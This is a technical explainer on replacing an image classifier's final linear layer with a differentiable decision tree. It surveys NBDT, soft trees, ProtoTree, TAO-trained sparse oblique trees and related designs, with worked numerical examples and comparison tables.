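# Replacing a Neural Network's Output Layer with a Differentiable Decision Tree

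## The output layer, decision trees and why people combine them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are learned from labelled examples. Almost all of them end with one layer that scores every class at once. A decision tree reaches its label in smaller steps, such as first choosing between animal and vehicle and then, if animal, between cat and dog. Researchers have been trying to combine the two since about 1990. The best-known recent attempt is *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), which replaces only the network's last layer with a tree and names the result a neural-backed decision tree, or NBDT.

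### How an image classifier ends

All the layers before the last one make up the backbone, which turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The final linear layer holds one weight vector of the same length for each class. To compute a class's raw score, or logit, the layer takes the inner product of that class's weight vector and the feature vector, meaning it multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products.

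Consider a toy network with two features and three classes, whose backbone turns a picture into the vector (2, 1). The weight vectors are (1, 0.5) for cat, (0.25, 1) for dog and (−0.5, 0.5) for truck, so the logits are 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities p using pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The exponentials are 12.18, 4.48 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum gives 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for truck. This arrangement is called a flat softmax because all the classes are on one level, with no grouping.

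Training needs a measure of how wrong such an answer is. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.35 if the picture shows a cat, 1.35 if it shows a dog and 3.35 if it shows a truck. Only the correct class's probability enters the formula. For a picture of a dog, the loss would therefore be the same if the network had given the 70.5% to truck instead of cat, although most people would find mistaking a dog for a cat far more forgivable.

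Gradient descent works out how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation calculates these slopes, starting at the loss and moving backwards through the final layer and then the backbone. It works only if every step along the way has a usable slope.

### Decision trees and the trouble with hard splits

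*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives an example of a small decision tree that a bank uses to approve or refuse credit applications. The root node checks whether the customer already has a loan with the bank. If so, the bank refuses the application. Otherwise, the next node checks the account balance, and the bank refuses anyone with less than 10,354.5. The last node checks age, and the bank approves only customers older than 26.5 years. A 24-year-old with no loan and a balance of 12,000 is therefore refused, and anyone can see from the tree that age is the reason. Nodes that choose among children are called inner nodes, and the nodes where paths end are called leaves.

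Each node in the bank's tree compares one quantity with one threshold, which cuts the space of possible inputs along a line parallel to an axis. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several quantities with a threshold, so the cut can run at any angle. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg point out in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* that where the true boundary is slanted, a tree of one-feature splits has to approximate it with a staircase, while an oblique tree may need only one node. A linear layer already contains oblique splits. In the toy network, for example, cat outscores dog exactly when 0.75x₁ − 0.5x₂ is greater than zero.

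The classic way to build a tree is greedy. The algorithm scores the candidate splits by how well they separate the classes, keeps the best one, divides the examples accordingly and repeats this on each part. It never revises an earlier split. With one-feature splits the search is easy, since n examples with d features allow only n × d distinct splits. For oblique splits, Murthy and colleagues give an upper bound of 2ᵈ times the number of ways to pick d examples out of n. With 100 examples and 10 features, there are 1,000 one-feature splits and up to about 18 quadrillion oblique ones. Their program, OC1, therefore looks for a good split rather than the best one, using a mix of hill climbing and random jumps.

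Gradient descent can't search for hard splits. A hard split outputs 1 for right or 0 for left, and a small change to one of its weights almost never changes that output, so the slope is zero. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps and the slope is undefined. The problem is worse for a hybrid than for a tree alone, because the gradient also can't reach the backbone beneath the tree. *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression* (2025) describes the same obstacle for a learned transformation that feeds a hard tree, where there is no straightforward way to compute the gradient that would improve the transformation.

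The standard remedy is a soft split, which sends an input right with a probability between 0 and 1, given by the sigmoid function. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, writes it as 1 / (1 + exp(−z/γ)), where z is the amount by which the input clears the threshold and γ is a temperature. As γ shrinks to zero, the soft tree turns back into the hard one. If z is 0.2 and the temperature is 1, the probability of going right is 55%, and its slope with respect to z is about 0.25. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 88% and the slope is about 1. At 0.01, the decision is almost certain and the slope is only about two ten-millionths, so softness alone does not guarantee that training works. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, ran into this problem when some of their nodes got stuck sending nearly everything one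 way, and they had to add a penalty for lopsided splits.

Nodes with more than two children can use a softmax instead of a sigmoid. Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, give each branch its own weight vector and apply a softmax to the scores. With two branches, this is equivalent to a sigmoid of the difference between the scores. In either case, the probability of reaching a leaf, called its path probability, is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root. If a picture gets 90% for animal at the root and then 80% for cat, the cat leaf has a path probability of 72%. A product of smooth functions is smooth, so training can pass slopes back from a loss at the leaves through every decision and into the backbone.

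Gradient descent can now train trees with hard splits as well as soft ones. Marton does this for trees that split on one feature at a time, using a straight-through operator, which keeps the hard decision when computing the output but substitutes a usable slope when computing the gradient. His trees do well on tabular data, but he still lists tree-based models among the methods that struggle with images.

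### What each half lacks

In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) begin their case for a hybrid with a gap in the usual explanations of image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels in the input image that most affected the prediction. The paper shows saliency maps for two photographs of water birds given to a network trained on bird species. The maps are nearly identical and both cover the bird, yet the network labelled one bird an eared grebe and the other a horned grebe, and one of the labels was wrong. The maps show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. Someone debugging the model would want to know whether it had already made a mistake in telling animals from vehicles or had only confused two similar species, and they can only find out if the model makes its prediction in steps.

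A decision tree classifies in steps, but trees trained on raw images classify poorly. Wan and colleagues found that they trail neural networks by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest gap on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Part of the reason is that the brightness of a single pixel carries very little information about what a picture shows. Frosst and Hinton add that a node deep in the tree is fitted to only a small fraction of the training data, so it tends to learn chance patterns in that sample.

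A decision tree that reads a backbone's features instead of pixels comes close to the network's accuracy only when there are few classes. On CIFAR10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, Wan and colleagues measured 94.97% accuracy for a standard network, ResNet18, and 93.97% for a classic tree built on its features. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, the network reached 75.92%, the classic tree 64.45%, and an oblique tree from OC1 38.67%. Good features are therefore not enough when a greedy search builds the tree.

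A tree on a backbone can explain only the last stage of the computation, and the backbone remains as opaque as before. Wan and colleagues concede that it is harder to gain insight from a tree when each decision is itself the output of a neural network. A node in the bank's tree compares a balance with a number, whereas a node in an NBDT compares inner products of features that nobody has named.

### From mixtures of experts to NBDT

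Neural networks and decision trees developed separately until the 1990s, according to the survey of "neural trees" by Li, Song and colleagues (2022). Around 1990, some researchers trained trees to imitate small networks, and others used trees to design a network's layers. The direct ancestor of the differentiable tree is the hierarchical mixture of experts, which Jordan and Jacobs published in *Neural Computation* in 1994. Its inner nodes are soft splits, and its leaves are small linear models whose outputs the tree blends.

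*Soft Decision Trees* (İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, 2012) described that architecture as a soft tree with a fixed shape and proposed one that grows node by node. On a toy curve, the new soft tree needed seven nodes to match a hard tree with 37. In accuracy on ten two-class problems, however, it won three, lost two and tied five, so soft splits reduced tree size more reliably than they improved classification.

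In *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015) extended the use of tree output layers to large image collections. They replaced a deep network's softmax output with a forest of soft trees and trained everything together. On ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, seven such models combined missed the correct label in their top five guesses 6.38% of the time, compared with 6.67% for the best version of GoogLeNet, the network they had built on. Tree output layers could evidently compete, but Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht (2019) point out in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests* that the soft forest loses an advantage of conventional trees, in which each input passes through only a few nodes.

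Frosst and Hinton instead aimed for a single tree that a person could follow. They first trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and one of the easiest image benchmarks. They then trained a soft tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions, a technique called distillation. The network reached 99.21% accuracy, the distilled tree 96.76%, and a soft tree trained on the labels alone at most 94.45%. Distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree trained on labels alone and the network.

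The NBDT appeared as a preprint in 2020 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. It builds on the fact that a final linear layer is already a degenerate tree, with every class attached directly to a single root. Wan and colleagues add levels between the root and the classes, and derive the new nodes' weights from the layer's weights.

### What would count as interpretable

Jordan and Jacobs, like Kontschieder and colleagues, built their trees to learn faster or predict better. Frosst and Hinton wanted a model whose decisions they could explain, and so did Wan and colleagues, who also hoped to improve accuracy. This aim is usually called interpretability, a term with no agreed meaning. Wan and colleagues choose a testable definition, that a model is interpretable if a person can validate its prediction, "determining when the model has made a sizable mistake". They credit this definition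 to Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

The attribution is a little loose, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard interpretability as a latent property that can't be measured directly, only inferred from what people manage to do with a model. Noticing a sizable mistake is one of three such outcomes in their experiments, along with predicting the model's output and following the model when doing so is beneficial. Their results also give reason to doubt that transparency helps by itself. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. They all saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula's internals. In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the formula priced them far too high. Participants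 who could see the internals were less likely to correct the error. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a line of text drew attention to the unusual apartments, which suggests that the extra detail had been too much to take in.

Wan and colleagues count a model as interpretable only if it helps people catch more mistakes, so containing a tree is not enough. They ran surveys to test this, and they argue that such tests require a model with three properties. Its decisions must be discrete and sequential, so that there is one path to inspect. Each leaf must stand for exactly one class, so that the path leads to one answer. There must also be a single tree, because no one path accounts for the prediction of an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are averaged). The forests of Kontschieder and colleagues fail the third condition because they average many trees, and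 Frosst and Hinton's tree fails the second because each of its leaves holds a probability for every class.

For the NBDT, Wan and colleagues make three claims that go beyond its having these properties:

- The network keeps its accuracy. With a tree head it should classify about as well as the same backbone does with a flat softmax, up to datasets the size of ImageNet.
- Training with the tree teaches the network higher-level concepts. If an inner node has really learned animal against vehicle, it should send a turtle to the animal side even when the training data contained no turtles.
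- Uncertain decisions do less damage. A near coin-toss at the root need not ruin the prediction, because confident decisions further down can outweigh it. In a classic tree, as Li and colleagues note, there is no way to recover from a wrong turn.

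## Choosing which kind of tree to put on the network

Researchers have replaced the final linear layer with many kinds of tree. The designs differ in what each inner node computes, what each leaf holds and how training sets the weights, and these choices largely determine what the model is good for. When each leaf stands for one class, the path to it has a fixed meaning. Giving each leaf its own small classifier tends to make the model more accurate, but the path may then have little influence on the answer.

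Li and colleagues sort three decades of this work by how closely the tree and the network are joined. Some methods keep the two separate, such as early trees that imitated networks. Others build a class hierarchy, a tree showing which classes belong together, into the network's architecture, loss or labels, but the network still classifies in one step. Li and colleagues reserve the name "neural decision tree" for models that send an input through branching decisions.

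The survey describes all such models with the same parts. A router at each inner node computes the probabilities of that node's children, and a solver at each leaf makes the prediction. Some trees also have a learner on each edge, which transforms the features before they reach the next node, though most pass the features down unchanged. The survey classifies the trees mainly by their solvers. A fixed leaf, which it calls a "bigot", makes the same prediction for every input that reaches it, while a classifier leaf, which it calls an "expert", runs a classifier whose prediction depends on the input.

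### Soft routers with fixed leaves

In the deep neural decision forests of Kontschieder and colleagues, the network's last fully connected layer supplies the split at every node of every tree. Each of its outputs passes through a sigmoid and becomes one node's probability of sending the input left. Each leaf holds a probability for every class, and a tree's prediction is the average of its leaves' distributions, weighted by path probability:

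p(k | x) = Σₗ πₗ(x) · qₗ(k)

Here πₗ(x) is the path probability of leaf l for input x, and qₗ(k) is the probability that leaf l gives to class k.

Training alternates between the leaves and the network. While the routing stays fixed, finding the best leaf distributions is a convex problem, so it has no poor local optima, and Kontschieder and colleagues solve it without gradients. Each leaf keeps a tally for every class, and each training example adds to its own class's tally the share of the tree's probability for that class that came from that leaf. Suppose a picture of a cat reaches leaf A with probability 0.8 and leaf B with probability 0.2, and that A currently gives 60% to cat and B gives 30%. The tree gives cat 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54. Leaf A supplied 89% of that, so its cat tally grows by 0.89 and B's grows by 0.11. After a pass through the training data, each leaf's tallies, divided by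 their sum, become its new distribution. Backpropagation then updates the network while the leaves stay fixed.

The drawback is that every round of training needs two passes through the data. Frosst and Hinton avoided this by training leaves and routers together with backpropagation, but this seems to reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained the same tree both ways on CIFAR10, the version with backpropagated leaves did worse. They suspect that gradient descent can't tune the leaves well because they play too small a part in the computation, since each leaf's distribution is fixed and has no connection to the features.

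Frosst and Hinton's tree also has no backbone. Each inner node applies one learned filter to the raw pixels, which works for handwritten digits but is too weak for photographs. To make the routers stronger, Li and colleagues put a complete VGG-13, a standard image network, into every router of a CIFAR10 tree. Accuracy rose slightly, but the number of parameters rose enormously. Feeding the tree features from an intermediate layer of a single VGG-13 improved accuracy far more, which is the main practical argument for keeping a backbone.

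ProtoTree, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the backbone and changes what the nodes compute. Each node holds a prototype, a learned vector in the same space as the backbone's features for small patches of the image. The input goes one way if some patch closely resembles the prototype and the other way if none does. Training also moves each prototype onto the most similar patch in the training images, so a person can look at a piece of a photograph instead of a list of numbers. A bird might follow a path for images with a red throat and no striped wing, for example. Nauta and colleagues also update the leaves after every small batch, which reduces computation by removing the second pass through the data.

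Of the designs with fixed leaves, this one has the nodes that are easiest to inspect, but the patches they show are not always informative. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, some prototypes showed the background of the picture instead of the object. They also doubt that a single patch can represent everything that distinguishes a class. And the tree compares patches using the backbone's features, so it does not explain why the backbone gives two patches similar features.

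A different line of work uses soft trees to make a network smaller. In a soft tree with sigmoid routers, no probability is ever exactly zero, so every input visits every node, and a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves. Hazimeh, Ponomareva and colleagues (2020), in *The Tree Ensemble Layer*, replace the sigmoid with a "smooth-step" function that is exactly 0 below −γ/2, exactly 1 above γ/2, and between them follows the curve

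S(t) = −2t³/γ³ + 3t/(2γ) + 1/2

With γ = 1, a score of 0.25 gives a probability of 84%, and any score above 0.5 gives exactly 100%, so the computation can skip the other branch. On one medical dataset, the average number of leaves that an input reached in a tree of depth 10 fell quickly towards one during training. At that depth, training was more than ten times as fast as with the sigmoid.

Hazimeh and colleagues then replaced most of the fully connected layers of a small image network with a sum of such trees, and trained the trees and the remaining layers together. Each leaf held a constant vector of raw class scores. Accuracy on CIFAR10 was 72.96%, against 72.78% with the original layers, a difference well within the noise. The number of parameters fell from 7.5 million to 0.93 million, and the test loss fell by 28%. They attribute the lower loss to greater confidence in correct predictions,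 but less confidence in wrong ones would also reduce cross-entropy.

The saving would not carry over to every network. This one had only two convolutional layers and several large fully connected ones, whereas ResNet18 ends in one small linear layer and reaches about 95% accuracy on the same pictures. The Tree Ensemble Layer sums the outputs of its trees, so there is no single decision path to inspect. It suits someone who wants a compact network and does not need explanations.

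### Classifiers at the leaves

The hierarchical mixture of experts of Jordan and Jacobs already had classifiers at its leaves. Adaptive neural trees, which Tanno and colleagues introduced in 2019, extend the idea by distributing a whole network across the tree. Each edge can carry layers that transform the features, each inner node routes inputs with a small network, and each leaf has its own classifier. The tree starts small, and according to Marton, the algorithm at each step either splits a node or deepens an existing path, whichever lowers the loss on held-out data. The soft tree's shape therefore depends on the data, but the growth is greedy, as in a classic decision tree, and can produce a poor structure.

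ViT-NeT, from 2022, is closer to an output layer. Its backbone is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The tree on top uses prototypes much as ProtoTree does, but each leaf runs a classifier instead of holding a fixed distribution.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of replacing fixed leaves with linear classifiers on CIFAR10. They trained a large binary tree with fixed leaves, then pruned the branches that few images reached. They then trained a second tree with exactly the same shape and initial weights, but with a linear classifier at each leaf. The second tree was much more accurate, even though the pruning had tailored the shape to fixed leaves.

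They explain that fixed leaves constrain every decision above them. If only one leaf represents cats, every router on the path to it must send cats down the correct branch, and a mistake near the root carries through to the prediction. A classifier leaf can predict any class, so a cat sent down the wrong branch can still be classified correctly. Training then puts no particular pressure on the routers to separate meaningful groups, and Li and colleagues could not tell what each node had learned.

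They next let an algorithm search for the best shape, starting from a large tree with classifier leaves. The search often ended in a single branch, which is a flat classifier, and this was the most accurate model in the comparison. The same thing had happened with SeBoW, a 2021 method that searches for tree-shaped networks, as its authors confirmed to Li and colleagues. The tree structure adds little when accuracy is the only goal and each leaf can predict any class.

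This is one experiment on ten classes, with small convolutional networks inside the trees, so it does not show how well a tree would perform on a strong shared backbone. But it is evidence against using classifier leaves to make predictions explainable. A person could follow the path correctly and still learn little about the prediction, because most of the classification may happen at the leaf.

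The weakness of fixed leaves, by contrast, is that the result depends on the random starting point. From one start, Li and colleagues' tree found a partly sensible grouping with a branch for animals, so an elephant, which was not among the training classes, could at least reach the animal branch. From another start, the same procedure gave a tree with no recognisable groups and lower accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which each leaf has a classifier with a built-in preference for one class. They know of only one existing model with both a class hierarchy and classifier leaves, a network whose shared early layers split into branches that each distinguish a subset of the classes.

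### Nodes made from the network's own weights

An NBDT doesn't depend on a lucky initialization because it learns no separate routers. Its inner nodes use averages of the final linear layer's class weight vectors, so the trained network already has the information needed to group the classes. Each leaf holds one class, so there are no leaf distributions to fit. In the survey's terms, this is a tree with fixed leaves. The same network can continue training with the tree in place.

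### A sparse tree fitted to a frozen network

All the designs so far change the network or at least train it further. Someone who wants to understand a network already in use may prefer to leave it alone and fit a tree to its features. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, keep the convolutional part of a trained network, which produces the features, and train a hard oblique tree, with one class at each leaf, to do the job of the remaining layers. The tree is sparse, meaning that most weights at each node are exactly zero, so a person can see which features matter for a decision.

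A greedy algorithm is poor at finding such trees, and gradient descent cannot train them directly. Hada and colleagues use tree alternating optimization, or TAO, which minimises

E = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(xₙ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The first sum is the classification loss over all training examples. In the second, ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights at node i, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. The method improves one level of the tree at a time:

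1. Start with a complete tree of a chosen depth and random weights, and send every training example down it. Note which examples reach each node.
2. Begin at the bottom. Give each leaf the most common class among the examples that reach it.
3. Move up a level. For each example at an inner node, check what the tree would predict if the example went left and if it went right, with all the other nodes unchanged. The child with the lower loss becomes the example's "pseudolabel".
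4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts these pseudolabels from the features, with the penalty on nonzero weights. Its weights become the node's new weights.
5. Continue up to the root, then start another round from the bottom. Stop when the total hardly improves.
6. Remove nodes that send everything the same way and branches that no examples reach.

Suppose a picture of a dog reaches the root, where the left subtree would classify it as a cat and the right subtree would classify it as a dog. The picture's pseudolabel is "right". If both subtrees would classify it as a truck, either branch gives the wrong answer, so the picture has no influence on the root's new weights.

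Step 4 turns the difficult problem of optimizing a whole tree into a series of ordinary two-way classification problems. Nodes at the same depth never share an example, so TAO can process them in parallel. Finding the best linear split is still intractable in general, so TAO approximates it with logistic regression. If the algorithm accepts only changes that improve the solution to a node's own problem, the total E can never rise. Unlike a greedy algorithm, TAO revisits every split in each round, but it may still end at a solution that is only locally good.

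Hada and colleagues tested the method on VGG16, a larger relative of VGG-13, with pictures from 16 ImageNet classes. The last convolutional layer gave 8,192 features. Raising λ produced smaller trees that used fewer features:

| Classifier on the features | Test error | Nodes in the tree | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own remaining layers | 6.79% | none | all |
| Tree with λ = 0.01 | 7.62% | 51 | 4,423 |
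| Tree with λ = 1 | 7.90% | 39 | 1,366 |
| Tree with λ = 33 | 9.56% | 31 | 408 |

The smallest tree has one leaf per class and uses 5% of the features. Its error rate is about 2.8 percentage points higher than the network's. The authors chose the tree with λ = 1 for most of their analysis because it was nearly as accurate as the best one and used less than a third as many features.

In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán multiply the penalty at each node by the number of examples there raised to a power α. With α = 0 the method is ordinary TAO, and with α = 1 the penalty per example is the same at every node. They do this because the original formula leaves many more nonzero weights in nodes near the root than in nodes near the leaves. The root handles all the examples, so its classification loss is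 a large sum, and the same penalty matters less by comparison.

The test used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The tree read 400 features and had a maximum depth of five. The best version, with α = 1, had a test error of 11.7% with 1,298 nonzero parameters. The network's own fully connected layers have 59,134 parameters, and their error was only about one percentage point lower. A tree from CART, the standard greedy algorithm with one-feature splits, had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4% on the same features.

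When TAO trained one-feature trees, it did only a little better than CART, with an error of 21.8% and 4,400 nodes, so most of the gain came from letting each node combine several features. Oblique splits are not enough by themselves, though, since OC1's greedy oblique trees did worse than ordinary ones on the CIFAR100 features that Wan and colleagues used. Oblique splits seem to work when the training method can revise them, but the evidence for this covers only easy problems, with 10 and 16 classes.

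The Fashion-MNIST tree has 12 leaves for ten classes, so a person can see the whole tree quickly. Its root uses 122 features to separate shoes and bags from most of the clothes. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán found that one node needs only 32 features to separate sneakers from bags, while another needs 193 to separate coats from shirts, which look much more alike.

The tree and backbone can't be trained end to end, because the gradient of the hard splits is zero almost everywhere, so the backbone gets no useful gradient from backpropagation. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say they currently have no way around this, but that it doesn't matter if the aim is to understand the original network's features. It is a limitation for anyone who wants the tree to shape the backbone, because the features were learned with the layers that the tree replaces and can't adapt to the tree afterwards. Training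 a soft tree and hardening it at the end would restore the gradient but usually lowers accuracy.

### Training hard trees by gradient descent

Several groups have tried to combine hard decisions with gradients. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) uses the straight-through operator for one-feature splits. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every feature. To make a prediction, the node picks the feature with the highest score, passes the difference between that feature and its threshold through a sigmoid, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. The gradient calculation leaves out the picking and the rounding. If the sigmoid gives 0.55, the input goes entirely one way, but the weights change as if the decision had been the soft 0.55. Because every feature has its own threshold, a node can switch to another feature during training and later return to the old one without losing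 the old threshold.

Marton and colleagues report better results than existing methods on two-class benchmarks and competitive results on benchmarks with more classes. The technique's weakness is that gradient descent improves a different function from the one that makes the predictions. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) argue in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* that the resulting errors can build up over many training steps, especially on large datasets.

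Panda and colleagues' own method, DTSemNet, rewrites a hard oblique tree as an equivalent neural network, in which the class with the highest output is always the one the tree would predict. The network uses only linear operations and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each weight in the tree corresponds to one trainable weight in the network, and the network's other weights are constants. Ordinary gradient descent therefore trains the hard tree itself, with no conversion afterwards. They found DTSemNet more accurate than all the other methods they compared, including TAO, on every classification dataset they tried.

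*Differentiable Decision Tree via "ReLU+Argmin" Reformulation* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites a hard oblique tree exactly. ReLU marks each branching decision with either an exact zero or some other value, and an argmin, which returns the position of the smallest number in a list, then identifies the leaf the input reaches. On average, the trees' test accuracy was 7.54% higher than CART's, and they did better than 14 other methods.

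None of these results shows that such a tree works as the output layer of an image network. Apart from MNIST, all of the datasets that Panda and colleagues used are tables. Their trees have also replaced networks in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, but the tasks with discrete actions had at most 32 input numbers. GradTree looks like a poor candidate because one-feature splits did badly on the Fashion-MNIST features. The exact oblique methods are more promising because they consist of ordinary network operations. In principle, a gradient could pass through them into a backbone, which the TAO hybrid does not allow. It is not yet known whether this would train well with hundreds of classes.

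### The unexplained backbone

Except for Frosst and Hinton's tree and adaptive neural trees, the hybrids above take their features from a network that nobody can interpret. Li and colleagues consider this a serious loss. They expect an interpretable model to show what each part has learned and why the model decides as it does. An NBDT can partly meet the first requirement, since a node may separate animals from vehicles, but in their view it fails the second. The backbone does the difficult work of turning pixels into features that separate the classes, and the tree only starts from those features. Someone who sees a picture sent to the animal side learns that its features were animal-like, but not what in the picture made them so.

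The objection is sound, but the alternatives have a similar problem. An adaptive neural tree takes raw images as input, but each of its routers is a small neural network and therefore a black box itself. In deep trees that transform the image along every edge, the number of parameters also roughly doubles with each level. None of the twelve models that Li and colleagues compare both starts from raw data and has routers that decide in a transparent way. ProtoTree and ViT-NeT have transparent routers, but both depend on a backbone.

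Knowing which features a decision depends on is useful even when nobody can name the features. Hada and colleagues showed this by using the tree to control the original network. The features they used are never negative, and the thresholds in their trees are practically zero, so the sign of a weighted sum decides each split. Setting every feature with a positive weight to zero therefore sends all inputs down the branch for negative sums. By making such changes along the path to lion, for example, they could make the tree classify every picture as a lion. They then applied the same changes to the features inside the network, with its original layers back in place, and it behaved like the tree most of the time. A tree that matched the network's answers but used the features differently would not have given them this control.

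Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also trace which parts of the picture a node uses, which is possible because each feature in a convolutional layer depends on a known region. The node that separates sneakers from bags relies mostly on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap above the toe. The network had mistaken one oddly shaped bag, which lacked that corner, for a shoe. When they drew the corner in, both the tree and the network classified it correctly. This is only one picture, and the region is only a partial explanation because it doesn't show what pattern the network responds to there. Still, it led them to the cause of a mistake, and finding such causes is one of the reasons for using a tree.

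The design determines how far such findings apply to the original network. In the frozen-network approach, the tree only approximates the layers it imitates, so the findings are certain only for the hybrid and have to be checked on the original network. In an NBDT or ProtoTree, the tree itself makes the prediction, so its path accurately describes the last stage of the computation, even if earlier stages remain hidden.

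### Which design suits which need

No design is best at everything, and someone who needs only accuracy has little reason to give up the flat softmax.

| Need | Design to consider | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One path to one class, with a backbone that can train with the tree | NBDT | Nodes compare features that nobody has named |
| Decisions that a person can see as pieces of pictures | ProtoTree | Some prototypes show only background |
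| Understanding a network without changing it | Sparse oblique tree trained with TAO, as in Hada and colleagues | The backbone cannot learn from the tree, and the tests cover few classes |
| A network that grows its own branches | Adaptive neural tree | The path need not mean anything, and the growth is greedy |
| Fewer parameters in a network with large fully connected layers | Tree Ensemble Layer | Many trees contribute, so there is no single path |
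| A single tree that reads pixels directly | Frosst and Hinton's soft tree | Less accurate than a network even on handwritten digits |
| Hard decisions during training as well as in use | DTSemNet or the "ReLU+Argmin" tree | Unproven on top of an image backbone |

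## Building the class hierarchy and turning the last layer into decisions

To build an NBDT, Wan and colleagues cluster the class weight vectors of a trained network into a tree, then average them at the inner nodes. This averaging is why the tree can give a different answer from the layer it replaces.

### Clustering the class weights

Let wₖ be the weight vector of class k in the final linear layer. The clustering has four steps:

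1. Divide each vector by its length, ŵₖ = wₖ / ‖wₖ‖, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Put each class in a cluster of its own.
3. Merge the two closest clusters and make the merged cluster their parent.
4. Repeat step 3 until only one cluster remains, which is the root.

This is agglomerative clustering, and the tree it produces from a trained network's weights is called the induced hierarchy. Each merge reduces the number of clusters by one, so 100 classes give a binary tree with 99 inner nodes.

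Step 1 scales each class vector to length 1, so the distance between two class vectors depends only on the angle θ between them. The squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ. Without this step, two vectors that point the same way but have very different lengths would be far apart.

Once a cluster holds several classes, "closest" needs a definition. Kang and Lin (2021), in *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers*, identify the rule that Wan and colleagues used as Ward's method, which merges the pair of clusters A and B with the lowest cost

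Δ(A, B) = (|A| · |B|) / (|A| + |B|) · ‖m_A − m_B‖²

Here |A| is the number of classes in A and m_A is the mean of their vectors. The fraction grows with the size of the clusters, so Ward's method tends to merge large clusters late and produce fairly balanced trees. *HCL-FF* (2026) uses the same recipe, including Ward's method, to get class groups for a different kind of training. It first trains a linear classifier on a frozen backbone and then clusters that classifier's weights, so the original network doesn't need a linear output layer.

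For example, the toy network has weight vectors (1, 0.5) for cat, (0.25, 1) for dog and (−0.5, 0.5) for truck. The cosine is 0.65 between cat and dog, 0.51 between dog and truck, and −0.32 between cat and truck, so cat and dog merge first and truck joins them at the root.

### Turning the groups into decisions

Every node i now gets a weight vector nᵢ. For a leaf, this is the class's own vector wₖ. For an inner node it is the average over L(i), the set of leaves below the node:

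nᵢ = (1 / |L(i)|) · Σₖ wₖ, summing over the classes k in L(i)

Normalization affects which classes are grouped together, but the decisions use the original, unnormalized rows of the layer's weight matrix. The formula in the NBDT paper and the implementation both use these rows, though a diagram in the paper can mislead readers because it shows normalized vectors at the leaves.

To choose among the children of node i, the tree takes the inner product of each child's vector with the feature vector x and applies a softmax:

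p(j | i) = exp(⟨nⱼ, x⟩) / Σₘ exp(⟨nₘ, x⟩), summing over all children m of node i

The path probability of class k is then

p(k) = Πᵢ p(next node on the path to k | i), multiplying over the inner nodes i on that path

With soft inference, the prediction is the class with the largest p(k), while hard inference follows the likelier child at each step.

*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) proves that such products always form a valid probability distribution. A random walk that starts at the root and picks a child at each node using that node's probabilities must end at exactly one leaf, because the tree is finite and every step goes down. The chance of ending at leaf k is p(k), so these chances add up to 1. The paper also proves that the softmax probability of every decision can be recovered from the leaf probabilities, by dividing the total probability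 of the leaves below a child by the total for the leaves below its parent.

In the toy network, the animal node gets the average of (1, 0.5) and (0.25, 1), which is (0.625, 0.75). For the feature vector (2, 1), its score is 2.0, against −0.5 for truck, so the root gives animal 92.4%. Under the animal node, cat scores 2.5 and dog 1.5, which gives cat 73.1%. The path probabilities are 67.6% for cat, 24.8% for dog and 7.6% for truck. The flat softmax gave 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, so the order is the same, but truck's probability has more than doubled.

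The animal node's score of 2.0 is also the average of the cat and dog logits, 2.5 and 1.5. This always holds, because the inner product is linear:

⟨nᵢ, x⟩ = (1 / |L(i)|) · Σₖ ⟨wₖ, x⟩ = (1 / |L(i)|) · Σₖ zₖ

A node's score is the average of its leaves' logits zₖ. If the layer also adds a constant to each class's score, the average includes those constants. Wan and colleagues' implementation therefore runs the unmodified network and averages the logits for each node's leaves, without computing the node vectors.

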